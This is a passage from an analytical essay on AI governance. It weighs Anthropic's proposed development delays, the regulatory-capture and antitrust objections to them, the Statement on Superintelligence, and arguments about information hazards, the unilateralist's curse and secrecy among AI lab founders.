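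Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much these measures would delay advances in AI. In his median forecast, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. The six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this. He stresses that the uncertainty is wide. Even so, a delay that badly hurts a company in a close commercial race may give everyone else very little extra time, and its main value may be as evidence that the company means what it says.

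*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs, which a large lab with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models can't. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* added that someone with so much money at stake in the race deserves some scepticism when he asks for aggressive regulation.

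Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's June framework supports this claim. According to The Decoder, it would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most of the custom models that worry Sacks would fall well outside it.

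Those thresholds address much of the charge of regulatory capture, but they could exempt a lab that is trying to build superintelligence. SSI has had that goal since its first day, but it has no revenue, so the rules would apply to it only once its research spending passed $1 billion a year. Anthropic proposed reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what models can do. The second change would cover such labs, but it would also revive Sacks's objection, because small firms would then have to show that their models weren't dangerous.

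Sacks made a simpler argument in September. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) summarises it as telling the labs that they don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Anthropic has since shown that a lab can delay a model by itself. But a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and labs that agree to slow down together may break competition law. A Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages labs from cooperating on safety, whether or not the legal danger is real. It notes that one leading company said it expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

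A lawsuit soon made the legal worry concrete. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published the first of his two essays on pacing. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had written in the essay that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The suit may well fail, since agreeing in public is not the same as making a deal, but it still gives company lawyers a reason to advise their executives to say less.

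Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Lifland supported most of the five principles but thought making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wanted a pause in AI research followed by a serious attempt at an international deal.

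### A ban that names no leader

The Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". They included Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, who would be unlikely to agree on which company or country should lead, but didn't need to because the statement applied equally to everyone.

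The statement gives founders no favoured lab to resent, and it doesn't claim that the most responsible developer has a duty to go first. It could still draw attention to the rewards of building superintelligence, as any warning about it does. Most signatories gave up very little by signing, since they weren't building the technology. The heads of the leading labs, who would have had to give something up, didn't sign when it was published.

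The statement also leaves open who should build superintelligence if the ban ever ends. Someone who wants one careful project could sign it and argue for that project later, once the scientists and the public were satisfied. By then a single project might look less like one group's bid for power. But the ban would have to hold until then, and anyone who thinks it can't will see signing as a way to avoid the question.

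Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Zvi wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone who mattered. The question is useful for anyone who argues for a careful leader. Those who would favour such a pause want a leader only because they don't trust others to stop, while those who would oppose it want the technology soon and believe that a particular group can build it safely.

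### The case for saying less

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) describes many ways true statements can do harm, two of which are relevant here. An idea can be dangerous even without the details needed to carry it out, because people can learn from it what is worth attempting. Drawing attention to an idea people already know can also be dangerous, because it singles out one possibility from thousands. The statement "Whoever builds superintelligence first may control the future" carries both risks. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can advertise its value.

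*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) describes a separate danger in deciding alone whether to speak. Suppose several well-meaning people could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a risky idea, and each has to guess whether it would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, it will still happen if just one of them wrongly judges it beneficial.

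The chance that someone takes a harmful step rises quickly with the number of people able to take it. Suppose the step's true value is −1, each person's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and anyone whose estimate is above zero acts. One person would act 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person acts is 58% in a group of five and 82% in a group of ten. To bring the chance for a group of five back down to 16%, each member would have to wait for an estimate above about 0.8.

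Bostrom and his co-authors therefore recommend that people in this position be less ready to act alone. They can discuss the decision with others first, allow for the chance that they are the ones being too optimistic, or defer to what the group would decide. The advice applies at least as much to someone planning a lab as to someone planning a speech in favour of a single leader. OpenAI's founders needed a rich backer and some researchers to start a second lab, but they didn't need the agreement of anyone who thought it was a mistake.

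The example assumes that people make independent errors. Advocates who read the same essays and know the same people probably make similar errors, so asking a few friends would be a weak check. Asking someone at a rival lab, or someone who thinks the idea is dangerous, would be more useful.

Richard Ngo, who wrote *What just happened?*, has a broader explanation of how safety advocates go wrong. He calls it "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. His main example is the alignment researchers who meant to advance safety faster than capabilities but ended up helping three leading companies build more powerful AI.

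Ngo thinks individuals went wrong partly because nobody can check claims about what would otherwise have happened. A researcher who wants to do something exciting can nearly always imagine a future in which it helps. One common argument was that faster progress now would use up the easy improvements and so prevent a sudden jump later. He objects that people applied this argument to algorithms, investment and public understanding in turn, each time assuming that something else would keep progress slow.

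The community then failed to correct these mistakes. He thinks this was because its members, himself included, were extremely afraid of criticising powerful people in public. When he reread an old post that criticised AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, and he thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

The careful-leader argument has the weakness Ngo describes. The claim that "we must lead because someone worse otherwise will" depends on a guess about an alternative that nobody will observe, and the person guessing often stands to gain. But his evidence is mostly about research and products, not proposals for a leader. The same evidence could also be explained by AI being much easier to make more capable than to make safe. In that case, people who worked hard on both would have advanced capabilities more, even if they had reasoned well.

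### What silence costs

Ngo's remedy conflicts with the advice to be cautious about speaking. He wants people to demand honest public conversations about what happened, and to base their choices about whom to work for and fund partly on who is willing to have those conversations. If a group discourages members from speaking on their own, it may prevent reckless announcements, but it may also shield a powerful member from criticism.

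Keeping a plan private also prevents the public from judging it, even though it would affect everyone. If Altman and Musk had published their 2015 plan for a five-person governing group, someone would surely have asked who gave those five the right to decide. Outsiders could read about it only years later, after Musk sued.

Secrecy also tends to be selective. DeepMind withheld information from the public, who were least able to start a rival lab, but shared it with some of the people most able to do so. Its founders described their work privately at SpaceX, in front of two men who later backed a competitor. The public might have supported stronger oversight of DeepMind but couldn't ask for it, because the ethics board's membership was secret.

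People may forgive a plan they dislike more easily if they are told about it at the start than if they find out later. OpenAI's 2016 emails about sharing less of its science became public in 2024, when Musk was already accusing it of betraying its promise of openness. A frank statement at the launch would have put off some recruits, but it would also have weakened that accusation. This is only a plausible guess, because no lab has announced such a plan openly and kept people's trust. Openness doesn't guarantee trust either, since Anthropic's critics used its own public filing against it.

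A speaker can disclose part of a plan and withhold the rest. The most useful information for a competitor is a technical route, a timetable or the size of a lab's lead. The public mostly needs to know who would be in charge, who could overrule them and what would make them stop, and publishing this gives away very little that would help someone build AI.

### How well the cases support the advice

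The cases most support the advice that people who want a single leader for AI development should not propose themselves. Hassabis, Musk and Amodei were each suspected of wanting control for themselves, often by people who shared their fears about AI. An advocate with no lab to promote would at least avoid that suspicion, although ambitious founders might have found another reason to compete.

There is also good reason not to rely on a promise that only its maker interprets. Google let DeepMind's ethics board lapse after one meeting, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and OpenAI left its promise to yield out of its new principles. Amodei reached the same conclusion, writing that the only way to ensure that every company complied was "to mandate it in law". No frontier lab has yet had to obey a law like the one he proposes, so these cases are better evidence that voluntary promises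 are weak than that such a law would work.

The advice against briefing possible competitors in confidence has weaker support. It rests mainly on the SpaceX meeting, which took place after Altman and Musk had agreed on the outline of OpenAI.

It is too early to say whether speakers who bind themselves provoke less rivalry. The labs' quick agreement in September 2026 is encouraging, because in 2015 the people who worried about a leading lab responded by founding another. But agreeing in public takes little effort, and VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks later there were still no new laws or real enforcement, while the models kept improving.

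A request from several rival labs should also be harder to dismiss as one company's bid for power. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made such a request in July 2026, asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Sacks later accused Amodei of regulatory capture anyway, so a joint letter doesn't protect its signatories' employers for long.

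Amodei describes a quieter way to influence competitors. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Zvi likes this but worries that some candidates may praise the practice only to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company, but the method gives rivals a reason to copy a precaution without asking them to accept a leader.

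The advice to stay silent rests almost entirely on argument. People at MIRI once persuaded Connor Leahy not to release his copy of GPT-2, so a private conversation can prevent a publication, at least for a time. There is no known case of someone deciding not to found a lab because others kept quiet about the idea of a single leader, though such a case would be very hard to detect. If Byrnes was right in his exchange with Dai, dropping that idea while continuing to give the warnings would have prevented very little of the Singularity Institute's influence on DeepMind.
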